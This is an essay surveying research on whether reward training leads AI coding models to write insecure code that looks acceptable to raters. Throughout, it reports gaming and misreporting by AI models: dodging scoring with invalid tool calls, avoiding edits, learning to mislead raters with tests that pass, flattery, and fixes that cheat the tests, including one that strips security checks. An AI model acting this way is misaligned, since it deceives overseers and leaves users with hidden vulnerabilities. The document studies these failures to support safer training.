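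Compared with the one-line report, the false claim is deceptive inflation and the full log is overjustification. Training on what the rater sees favours the full log here, but it would have favoured the false claim if the rater had been slightly more trusting.

Lang and colleagues prove that if training on appearances produces a model that is not truly the best, and the truly best model does not look the best, then at least one of the two failures must occur. A model's apparent value equals its true value plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The trained model looks better than the truly best model but is worse, so its overestimation error must be larger (deceptive inflation), its underestimation error must be smaller (overjustification), or both.

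The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the highest-scoring behaviour with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. It also assumes that raters choose, with some randomness, according to the value they expect, and that they do not adjust their beliefs to the model they are judging. Raters who knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly would account for the ways its behaviour could mislead them.

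In expert-market terms, deceptive inflation resembles overcharging when an assistant falsely reports running a security scan, because it claims credit for work it did not do. Hiding an error is closer to undertreatment, because it leaves the job undone, whereas a mechanic who overcharges has still fixed the car. A tidy login function with an injection flaw can also count as deceptive inflation, although it contains no false statement, because the definition does not require an intention to mislead.

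Nursing home ratings are a closer parallel to false reports, because the homes supply much of the data themselves. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites two earlier studies that found substantial underreporting of problems on at least some measures.

Overjustification resembles overtreatment, but this match is looser. The long log tells the rater something true but does more harm than good. Needless defensive code, by contrast, often gives an impression of thoroughness that the task did not call for. If raters overvalue that code, it is deceptive inflation. The definitions of overjustification and deceptive inflation also overlap. The false claim in the table meets both because it removes the rater's underestimate and creates an overestimate.

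Lang and colleagues compare the trained model with the best possible one, while the covariance rule gives the change from the model before training. A coding model can therefore become more secure through training, because competence and security are correlated, and still fall short of the best possible model by claiming to have run tests it didn't run.

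## What trained coding models show

Theory doesn't settle whether preference training makes code more or less secure, so answering the question requires measuring trained models. One experiment compared a coding model before and after training on a signal that imitated hurried raters, but it measured correctness, not security. Other studies measure how secure current models' code is, but only after all training is complete, so they can't show which stage caused the flaws.

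### Training on the two easiest tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on fallible judgements makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, to imitate correct solutions to hard programming exercises. Each exercise came with 34 automated tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

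Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of such programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, raters mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The substitute therefore gave a reward of 1 to a program that passed the two easiest tests for its exercise, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Results on the full set of tests correlated less well with the verdicts (0.49).

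Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on any input. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written each program.

After the training, the share of programs that raters approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. On exercises that both versions of the model got wrong, raters approved 29.6% of the earlier version's programs and 47.9% of the later version's. Raters put slightly more effort into checking the later programs, spending 558 seconds compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests.

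The later version's faulty programs often passed every test the raters wrote, while the earlier version's typically failed the first one. These later programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. But they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so raters had to rely on running them. Readability got worse, although raters can see it, because the reward did not depend on it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training neglects qualities the reward leaves out than it is that training favours qualities that look good to raters.

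Selection for programs that pass simple tests could produce similar figures without the model learning anything about persuasion, although Wen and colleagues describe it as learning to mislead people. Suppose raters accept 10% of the wrong programs that fail a simple test and 60% of those that pass. If training raised the share of wrong programs that pass from 39% to 76%, raters would accept about 30% of wrong programs before training and 48% after it.

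As a control, Wen and colleagues trained another version with a reward for passing all the tests. It wrote correct programs more often, and raters' acceptance of its incorrect programs rose much less. This suggests that the gap between the easy tests and the full set caused most of the effect.

### The dispute over the experiment

In the other half of the study, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Raters accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it was trained with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes.

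Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code for the question-answering half of that study and found two serious problems. The software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded right. Under these conditions, a model can learn to argue convincingly but has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

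Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training but gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

They also ran the new model with the original cuts restored. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn the right answers, but it does not fully explain the original decline in accuracy, which disappeared with the change of model and prompt even though the text was still missing. Chandna and colleagues attribute the decline entirely to the missing information, which goes further than this run supports.

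Wen's team defended the design in a public reply, saying that popular training libraries also cut long inputs and that many companies, unlike the largest laboratories, may lack the computing power to avoid doing so. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but granted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. The reply makes the setup a more plausible model of poor supervision, but doesn't make it typical of well-run preference training.

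The programming half had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off about 35% of the prompts and limited each program to 384 tokens (word fragments). Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit rewarded dense code, which could explain why the programs became harder to read. But they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study, and they wrote in a forum version of their critique that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

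The control is another reason to think the programming result holds despite the length limits. The version trained on all the tests presumably had the same limits, yet raters accepted far fewer additional errors from it. The limits may have enlarged the effect, but they would not explain why it depended so much on the reward.

Even so, this evidence comes from one small model and ten raters. Nine of the ten made more errors after the model's training, and the average increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The raters were also looking for errors and were paid for finding them, while a rater who misses an SQL injection usually isn't looking for one.

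### Training on what users do

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the behaviour of people who use it for real work. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again. In a trial of the method on Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

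Users can notice all three improvements. An edit containing a vulnerability also counts as a success if the user keeps it, and a user who looks less closely will probably keep more edits.

An earlier Cursor system shows how small the penalty for a hidden flaw can be. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

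0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model learns to make a suggestion when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Suppose users accept 40% of suggestions like version B of the login function, for an average reward of 0.15. Version A looks just as good, but 5% of the users who would have accepted it notice the flaw, so its acceptance rate is 38% and its average reward is 0.13. Training slightly favours the secure version. But if a protection adds a visible check that lowers acceptance to 35%, the protected code's average reward is only 0.10, and training favours leaving the check out. These acceptance rates are invented, but the reward formula is Cursor's illustration.

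Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer, Cursor's coding model, found ways to earn better rewards without doing better work. In one, Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls (commands to read a file or run a program). Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

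In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it didn't write. The rate of edits would have dropped steeply without intervention, but Cursor saw the change in its monitoring and adjusted the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model serves real users. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, but users trying to get work done will complain. The researchers also argue that if the reward accurately captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

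This argument is a good one for problems that users notice while Cursor is still collecting their feedback, which currently arrives within an hour of an edit. Both cases also affected something Cursor could count. If the model gradually stopped including certificate checks, the number of edits and the number of complaints would stay the same. Cursor tests each new version for regressions before release, but Jackson and colleagues do not mention a security test. They expect feedback to become less frequent and more informative as models take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result. That should help with bugs that appear in use, but attackers may not exploit a security flaw until months later, if ever.

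User feedback can make a model worse in a way that users do notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

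Chandna and colleagues doubt Wen's experiment, but they accept that optimising deployed models for user feedback has misled people. In that case the problem was flattery, which users could see, so the public could identify it within days. Users who received slightly less secure code would have seen no problem to report.

### How often working code is secure

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that tests security on realistic programming work. They built it from 186 features in open-source Python projects. A programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that somebody later fixed. They removed the feature from the project and had a language model write a request for it that described what it should do but did not mention the vulnerability.

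A coding agent (a model with software that lets it read files and run commands) then adds the feature. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the old vulnerability has returned. People reviewed the security tests to make sure they accept any secure solution, not just the original fix.

Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent software. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most tasks, 57.0%, but only 11.8% of all tasks were solved with secure code, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. Gemini 3 Pro with SWE-agent solved the most tasks securely, 12.9%.

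One of the vulnerable solutions checked passwords for Django, a widely used web framework. When an account has no usable password, the secure version of the function runs a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one before rejecting the login. The agent's version skipped the dummy check, so an attacker could time the responses and work out which usernames exist. A rater who tried to log in would see the correct error message with either version.

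Zhao and colleagues chose tasks where a person had already made a security mistake, so these scores do not mean that four-fifths of all working AI-written code is vulnerable. A task entered the benchmark only if the original programmers' code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so that code would have scored 100% for working and 0% for security. The results therefore can't show that models write less secure code than people do.

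Other tests find a similar gap. In *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent produced code that was both correct and secure on 23.8% of tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study of four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They solved 83–95% of tasks, up from 44–61% for an earlier generation, but only 24–36% of their answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw. Checkmarx, which sells security software, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests.

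### Scores during 2026

Endor Labs, another security company, has tested new models on an extended version of SusVibes since February 2026. The first three rows of this table come from Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?*, and the others come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. In those first three rows, the last column is calculated from the other two columns.

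| Model and agent software | Reported | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | February–March | 69.8% | 10.1% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | February–March | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | February–March | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | September | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.0, Claude Code | September | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
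| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The last column is the most useful for judging security because it separates security from the ability to finish the task. The share in that column rose considerably during the year, though the best models still left the old vulnerability in more than half of their working solutions. Haynes suggests that the similar shares for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 reflect the difficulty of the problem more than a weakness in either model. This is possible, but earlier models had lower shares, so the figure can change.

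Memorisation complicates the comparison, because the fixes are public and models may have seen them in training. Endor Labs removes solutions that an agent recalled or looked up (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). Without this correction, Opus 5 would have led on security with 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 41.3%. The company has also refined its checks, so small differences between the older and newer scores mean little.

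Some of the improvement reflects reasoning about security. In one task, the agent had to restore a page showing the error log of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original code let anyone on the network read the log without logging in. Fable 5.1 read the surrounding code, worked out that files served this way bypassed the login check, and built a page that required a login. According to Compagna, no other combination on the leaderboard solved this task securely.

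Veracode, which also sells security tools, uses shorter tasks and tests for four kinds of flaw, and its results have moved less. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gave an average pass rate of about 55%, and its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave 56%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reports that the average reached 62% in October. But Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so some of the rise may come from the choice of models. Vonk also could not reconcile the average with the lower figures for individual kinds of flaw. The best score hardly changed, from 72% in October 2025 (Veracode, 2025) to 73% in October 2026.

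Pass rates varied widely by type of flaw. In October 2026, models passed 87.4% of the tests for weak cryptography and 83.7% of those for SQL injection. They passed only 18% for cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text can run as code in other people's browsers, and 12.6% for log injection, where a user's text reaches a log file unfiltered and can forge entries in it.

Ordinary use would rarely reveal any of these flaws, so raters' inability to see them can't explain why models avoid SQL injection far more often than log injection. Models usually write something like version B of the login function, even though few raters would penalise version A. Vonk points out that preventing log injection means tracing text through the whole program, whereas cross-site scripting has a standard remedy that models can learn from recent code. SQL injection has one too, since parameters prevent it. But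 a standard remedy can't be the whole explanation, because models still failed most of the cross-site scripting tests.

### Insecure examples, silent prompts and incomplete tests

Models may write vulnerable code simply because they learned from vulnerable code. Blain and Noiseux (2026) favour this explanation in *Broken by Default*. They asked each of seven models for 500 programs in areas where security matters and found a flaw in 55.8% of the programs.

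One common flaw was in C programs that reserve memory for n four-byte numbers. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the numbers need 2³² + 4 bytes, but a 32-bit counter wraps around at 2³², so the program reserves only 4 bytes and then writes far beyond them. A safe program checks n first, but Blain and Noiseux argue that most C code on the internet omits the check and that models have learned to omit it too.

Blain and Noiseux also asked models to review the security of 89 vulnerable programs that the models themselves had written. The models recognised the flaws in 70 of them (78.7%), which suggests that they often had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when writing. However, the test included only vulnerable programs, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%. Blain and Noiseux also used their own company's tool to find the flaws, and most of the models were small or old by 2026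 standards.

Users' failure to ask for security is another possible cause, but probably not the main one. In a smaller trial with five models, Blain and Noiseux found that explicit security instructions lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8% and made almost no difference to the memory flaws.

The standard prompt used by Zhao and colleagues already contained a general reminder about security. Also telling Claude 4 Sonnet which kind of vulnerability to avoid raised its secure score from 11.8% to 15.1%, but slightly lowered the share of working solutions, from 57.0% to 55.4%. Asking the model to work out the likely risks itself instead raised the secure score to 14.5%, but lowered the share of working solutions to 50.0%. Prompts that don't mention security therefore explain only a small part of the gap for that model. Newer models may respond better to instructions,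 but Endor Labs also tells its agents to follow security best practices, and the best of them still left most of the vulnerabilities in place.

The security of an agent's code also depends on the surrounding software. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), two agents built the same web application from prompts that specified its features but left the security choices open. The differences in their scores came mostly from the web framework the project used. A framework that applies protections by default can make an agent's code secure without any decision by the model.

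Rewards from automated tests could also be responsible, and they may matter more than raters' votes because developers train coding models mainly in simulated environments. In all 186 SusVibes tasks, the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests, so a model trained on those tests alone would have received full reward for writing the same code.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from two generations of Gemini that current training for reasoning improves the functionality of code more than its security. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro completed twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.1% compared with 18.3%). But on tasks that all four tested models solved, 21.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for the older model, averaged over the three kinds of agent software. With SWE-agent alone, the newer model was more secure. The comparison also cannot establish that training for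 reasoning caused the difference, because the two models may differ in their data, size and every stage of training.

Insecure examples can teach a model a bad habit that later training does not remove because the votes and tests miss the flaw. If preference training only leaves the habit in place, better raters could help, but so could better examples or security tests. Showing that preference training made code less secure would require evidence that the same model wrote more secure code before that training than after it.

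### A comparison that would isolate the effect

None of these studies makes that comparison for security. Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, but they measured correctness and used tests in place of votes. Endor Labs and Veracode compared finished models from different generations. Scores rose across generations, but this could happen whether preference training helps security, harms it or has no effect, since developers may also have improved the data, the models' general ability or the security tests in their training environments.

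A direct experiment would train several copies of one open model that can already write working code. The first copy would learn from ordinary programmers' choices within pairs of programs, and the second from security specialists' choices within the same pairs. A third would learn from the ordinary programmers' choices shuffled among the pairs, to show how much the code changes when the choices carry no information. A fourth would learn only from automated tests of whether the code works. All the copies should drift equally far from the starting model, because a copy that drifts further may change more regardless of what it learned from.

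Researchers would then give each copy and the starting model the same tasks and compare what share of their working code is secure. Some tasks should involve protections with a visible drawback, such as an extra check or a refused connection. Others should involve choices that look alike, such as Python's `random` and `secrets` modules. If raters' preferences make code less secure, the first copy should lose security mainly on the tasks with visible drawbacks. If it does no worse than the starting model on those tasks, the main problem is that raters' votes fail to correct insecure patterns the model already had.

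The experiment would need about 1,500 working programs from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the secure share from 40% to 35%, even if every program came from a different task. SusVibes has only 186 tasks, and repeated attempts at them would help less than new tasks, because a model that misses a danger once will often miss it again.

Companies that train coding models could run a simpler test with models they already have. If they kept a copy from just before preference training, they could compare its performance with that of the copy from just after. Outsiders usually can't do this, even with open models, because the early and final versions that developers publish tend to differ by several stages of training.

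## Verification: tools, specialists and AI reviewers

Whether preference training makes code less secure or just fails to make it more secure, the remedy starts with finding flaws before scoring the code. Static analysers, attack tests, specialists and other AI models can all find flaws that ordinary raters miss. But they all miss some flaws too, most of them raise false alarms, and a coding model trained on their judgments may learn to pass their checks without writing safer code.

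### A visible check that does not work

One of the tasks that Perry and colleagues gave programmers was to open files only if they were inside a folder called `/safedir`. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, show an answer that ChatGPT gave to this task. Its central lines amount to this:

```python
path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
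    raise PermissionError("Access not allowed")
```

The check blocks a request for `/etc/passwd`. But `/safedir_old/salaries.txt` also starts with `/safedir`, so the check lets it through. An attacker who can put a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file) inside the folder can also reach files elsewhere, because `abspath` simplifies the text of a path without following links.

A rater can easily confirm that this program restricts access, so economists would call the treatment verifiable. But verifiability doesn't help a rater who can't tell a sound path check from a weak one.

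Explaining the choices in a program helps somewhat. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding assistant that highlights important decisions, such as which hash function to use, and describes the alternatives the model considered. Eighteen programmers, mostly students, each did two tasks with it and two with an ordinary assistant. Their code had an average of 2.7 vulnerabilities with the highlighting and 3.9 without it, a 31% reduction. They also took about twice as long to accept a suggestion with the highlighting, 76 seconds compared with 36.

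On the folder task, people using the new assistant often chose `abspath` over a cruder check, but none chose `realpath`, which resolves symbolic links. One participant did solve the problem completely, using the ordinary assistant and outside documentation. The highlighting made some hidden qualities visible, but people still had to know which option the task needed.

### Static analysers

A static analyser would probably flag the vulnerable login function, because joining a user's text to a database query is a well-known pattern. It would be less likely to flag the profile page in Bappy and colleagues' study, which let anyone edit another person's profile. That code looks dangerous only to a reader who knows who should be allowed to edit each profile.

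*Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a systematic review, lists the usual weaknesses of these tools as frequent false alarms, poor performance on unfamiliar patterns and dependence on expert-written rules. They cost less than a human reviewer but can be too slow for reinforcement learning, which may need thousands of programs checked at every step. Many also need a complete program that compiles, while a coding model often writes only a fragment.

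A clean report also means little if the task gives the model no opportunity to introduce a vulnerability. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) trained a small model on programming puzzles and based 40% of its reward on Bandit, a static analyser for Python. In a trial with 20 prompts, Bandit found nothing wrong with any program from any version of the model, and a model can't learn security from a reward that every program earns. Most of the programs didn't work, and the best version of the model passed at least one test on only one of the 20 prompts.

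### Tests that attempt an attack

An attack test runs the program and tries to break in, for example by typing `alice' --` into the name field. False alarms are rare because a successful attack is close to proof of a flaw, but a program that passes may still be open to attacks the test didn't try.

BaxBench, a benchmark of small web applications, combines ordinary tests with real attacks. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) ran 28 of its tasks three times under each of three prompts, for $14 to $33 per set of 84 programs. Writing the attacks costs more, because somebody has to think of them first.

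Attack tests also need a program that accepts their input. In one of Farinha's runs, the security tests could not finish on 5 of the 28 programs written from an ordinary prompt. When the prompt listed security requirements, the number rose to 10, because the stricter programs rejected input that the attacks relied on. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that reliable signals from running the code are often weak or unavailable in vulnerability work generally, which is why some developers use trained models as judges.

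### Specialist reviewers

A specialist can find a flaw that no rule or test anticipates, such as the missing permission check on the profile page, but careful review is slow. McAleese and colleagues paid experienced programmers to review short pieces of code, and the median review took about 50 minutes. At that pace, reviewing 100,000 programs would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 40 people. These reviewers weren't security specialists, and they often didn't know the particular library the code used.

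Specialists' time probably goes further when they check the tests rather than individual programs, because a repaired test can score any number of programs. Rajan (2026) reports in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that the maintainers of one coding benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, which is a little over half an hour per task when averaged over all the benchmark's tasks.

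### CriticGPT

In June 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. Raters who can't see a flaw in code also can't tell when a review has missed it. So to train the model, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as a reviewer would. The contractors also had to check that an AI reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

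The contractors then ranked several reviews of the altered code, already knowing what a good review should find. A reward model learnt from these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to score well on it. Economists used a similar method when they took computers with a known fault to Austrian repair shops. Planting bugs seems to have been essential for CriticGPT, since versions trained without them did much worse.

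Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time when the errors were ChatGPT's own, and more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted. But CriticGPT reported non-existent bugs much more often than people did. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews were more thorough than contractors working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

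McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors re-examined the answer using its review, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of these cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a review, the rating dropped substantially only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged.

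The study did not train a coding model on the improved judgements. McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews would lead to better models, but warned that an AI reviewer could introduce consistent biases of its own.

### AI reviewers in 2026

AI reviewers now work on real projects, whereas CriticGPT reviewed only short snippets. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.5% of known vulnerabilities. The median review took 7.6 minutes and cost $3.65. At that price, 100,000 reviews would cost about $365,000. A large developer could afford to review a set of training comparisons this way, but perhaps not every program a model writes during reinforcement learning.

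The reviews listed 8.4 findings on average, and someone has to sort the real problems from the rest. Opus 5.5's training data may also include some of the fixes, since it runs to June 2026 and the benchmark contains no fixes made after that. Three other models could be tested on vulnerabilities fixed after their training data ended. Their results on these did not differ clearly from their results on older vulnerabilities, but for two of the models the uncertainty was large enough to hide a drop of 10 points or more.

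### Training with a vulnerability reward model

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, built a reviewer that takes less compute to use during training. For their method, SecCoderX, they used public collections of real vulnerabilities to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters that decides whether a program contains one named type of flaw. They also used a larger model to write 24,000 programming requests that were likely to lead to such flaws, which avoids the problem of Bandit having no flaws to detect.

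An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so rewarding security alone would encourage a model to write nothing. SecCoderX therefore compares each program with what the coding model wrote before this training. A program that the reward model classifies as secure scores 7.6 points if it is about as long as the original and shares 80% of its structure. A similar program with a vulnerability scores 2, and an empty one scores −3.

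The largest coding model in the study, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote secure code on 47.6% of test tasks before training and 54.0% after. Its score for working code fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined measure, which counts secure code only to the extent that it works, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. Two earlier methods of security training lowered the combined measure to about 20%, mainly because their models wrote much less working code.

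The security reward seems to have caused the improvement, because removing it while keeping the other rewards brought the share of secure code back down to 48.1%. But the models are small by 2026 standards, and on one of the two benchmarks an AI judge decided whether the code worked.

### Training with security tests

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used security tests instead of a trained judge. They had noticed that Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model, was less than half as likely as the more secure GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test for hidden risks. They first trained Qwen on examples of coding, planning for security and writing security tests, then tried two ways of improving it further.

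The first method was reinforcement learning, in which a program earned 1 if it worked and passed the security tests, 0.5 if it worked but failed them, and −0.5 if it failed both sets of tests. The second method used hints. The model wrote a program from an ordinary request, and training moved its choices towards those it would have made if someone had told it which vulnerability to avoid.

The table shows results on tasks held back from training. The last column for each kind of task is calculated from the other two.

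| Version of the model | New web applications: working | Working and secure | Secure share | Existing projects: working | Working and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.7% | 18.5% | 55% | 58.3% | 13.3% | 23% |
| After the examples | 47.7% | 32.2% | 68% | 62.0% | 12.7% | 20% |
| Examples, then rewards | 51.0% | 33.9% | 67% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 23% |
| Examples, then hints | 46.8% | 32.9% | 70% | 60.0% | 15.3% | 26% |

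On new web applications, the share of the model's code that both worked and was secure almost doubled, but most of that gain came from the examples. The rewards then raised the share of programs that worked, but working programs were no more likely to be secure. On existing projects, all the changes in security were small. When Wang and colleagues used only secure solutions as examples, the share of code that worked on existing projects rose to 62.0%, but the share that both worked and was secure fell to 9.3%.

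Wang and colleagues think the rewards taught the model little about existing projects because success was rare in training. About 15% of attempts on existing projects earned the full reward, compared with 30% of attempts at web applications. The model makes eight attempts at each request, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If each attempt has a 15% chance of full success, all eight will fall short 27% of the time, compared with 6% if the chance is 30%. The real shares of failed groups are probably higher, because successes cluster on easier tasks. A group with no secure program can still teach the model to write working code, but it can't teach the model to write secure code.

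The reward scale can also discourage a model from trying to write secure code. A model that reliably writes working but insecure code gets 0.5 each time. If it tries to add a protection, it gets 1 when it succeeds and −0.5 when it breaks the program. With a success rate of w, the average reward is 1.5w − 0.5, which exceeds 0.5 only if the model succeeds more than two-thirds of the time.

A model can learn from hints even when all its attempts fail. On the 78 SusVibes tasks with types of flaw that did not appear in the training data, training with hints raised how often the model wrote code that was both working and secure from 7.7% to 19.2%, while training with rewards raised it to 15.4%. General coding ability did not suffer, and every trained version did better than the original on a standard bug-fixing test.

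Another way to deal with rare success is to reward parts of a program. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model to mark the pieces of code that implement a protection, and gives a small reward for each. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote correct and secure C and C++ code on 38.5% of tasks, up from 28.9%, while standard reinforcement learning reached 26.9%. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score each step of a program as the coding model writes it, so that the coding model can abandon a risky approach early. Some of the training labels come from static analysers, so the scoring model may miss the same flaws that the analysers miss.

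### How large the security bonus must be

Suppose that adding a necessary protection lowers a program's visible score by 0.5. The developer checks a fraction a of programs and adds a bonus b to those that pass. If the check is perfect, a secure program earns a·b more than a vulnerable one on average. Training therefore stops favouring the vulnerable program once

a·b ≥ 0.5

If the developer checks every program, a bonus of 0.5 is enough. Checking 10% requires a bonus of 5.

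When a·b is 0.5, the two programs have the same average score, which corresponds to equal markups in the economic model. Only a larger bonus would improve the coding model's existing habits. With 10% checking, a bonus of 10 puts the secure program's average score 0.5 ahead. At an optimisation strength of λ = 2, a model that started by writing the two programs equally often would then write the secure one 73% of the time.

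Real checks make mistakes. Let m be the share of vulnerable programs that pass and f the share of secure programs that fail. A checked secure program then earns the bonus with probability 1 − f and a vulnerable one with probability m, so the condition becomes

a·b·(1 − f − m) ≥ 0.5

| Checker | Vulnerable programs it fails | Secure programs it fails | Bonus needed, 10% checked | Bonus needed, all checked |
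|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Good (invented figures) | 80% | 10% | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| SecCoderX's reward model, estimated | 81% | 56% | 20 | 2 |
| No better than chance | 80% | 80% | No bonus is enough | No bonus is enough |

A high detection rate is not enough to make a checker useful for training. Across four benchmarks, SecCoderX's reward model caught an average of 81% of vulnerable programs, and 59% of its warnings were correct. If half the programs were vulnerable, it also flagged 56% of the secure ones, which is the figure in the table. On PrimeVul, the hardest of the four, only 50% of its warnings were correct. Under the same assumption, it flagged secure programs there about as often as vulnerable ones, so a reward based on its verdicts would hardly distinguish them.

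Checking programs less often and giving a larger bonus may not save a developer money. With a perfect checker, cutting the share of programs checked from 10% to 1% raises the necessary bonus from 5 to 50. The scores also become much noisier. If the bonus is the only source of noise, measuring the same advantage takes about 11 times as many programs, which means slightly more checks than before, even at a tenth of the rate. People who know about a rare but severe penalty can change their behaviour before anyone checks them, but a model in training learns only from the scores it receives.

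### Learning the checker's blind spots

A coding model may learn to pass a check without fixing the problem. Rajan measured how often tests allow this, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes. A model saw part of the correct fix and tried to write a wrong one that still passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. One of the wrong fixes configured encryption only for the file names that appeared in the test.

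These attackers were trying to cheat, which a coding model in training may never do. Rajan therefore also examined 873 successful solutions that other researchers had used to train an open coding agent. An AI review judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong, although the tests had accepted them. One of these removed two security checks from a login service, including the requirement to use an encrypted connection. Another recognised the test's random numbers and looked up the expected answers in a table.

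The effect on the trained model may still be small. Rajan cites a controlled experiment on basic Python exercises in which training with leaky tests changed results on new tasks by only 0.2 percentage points. But those exercises are simpler than real projects and did not concern security.

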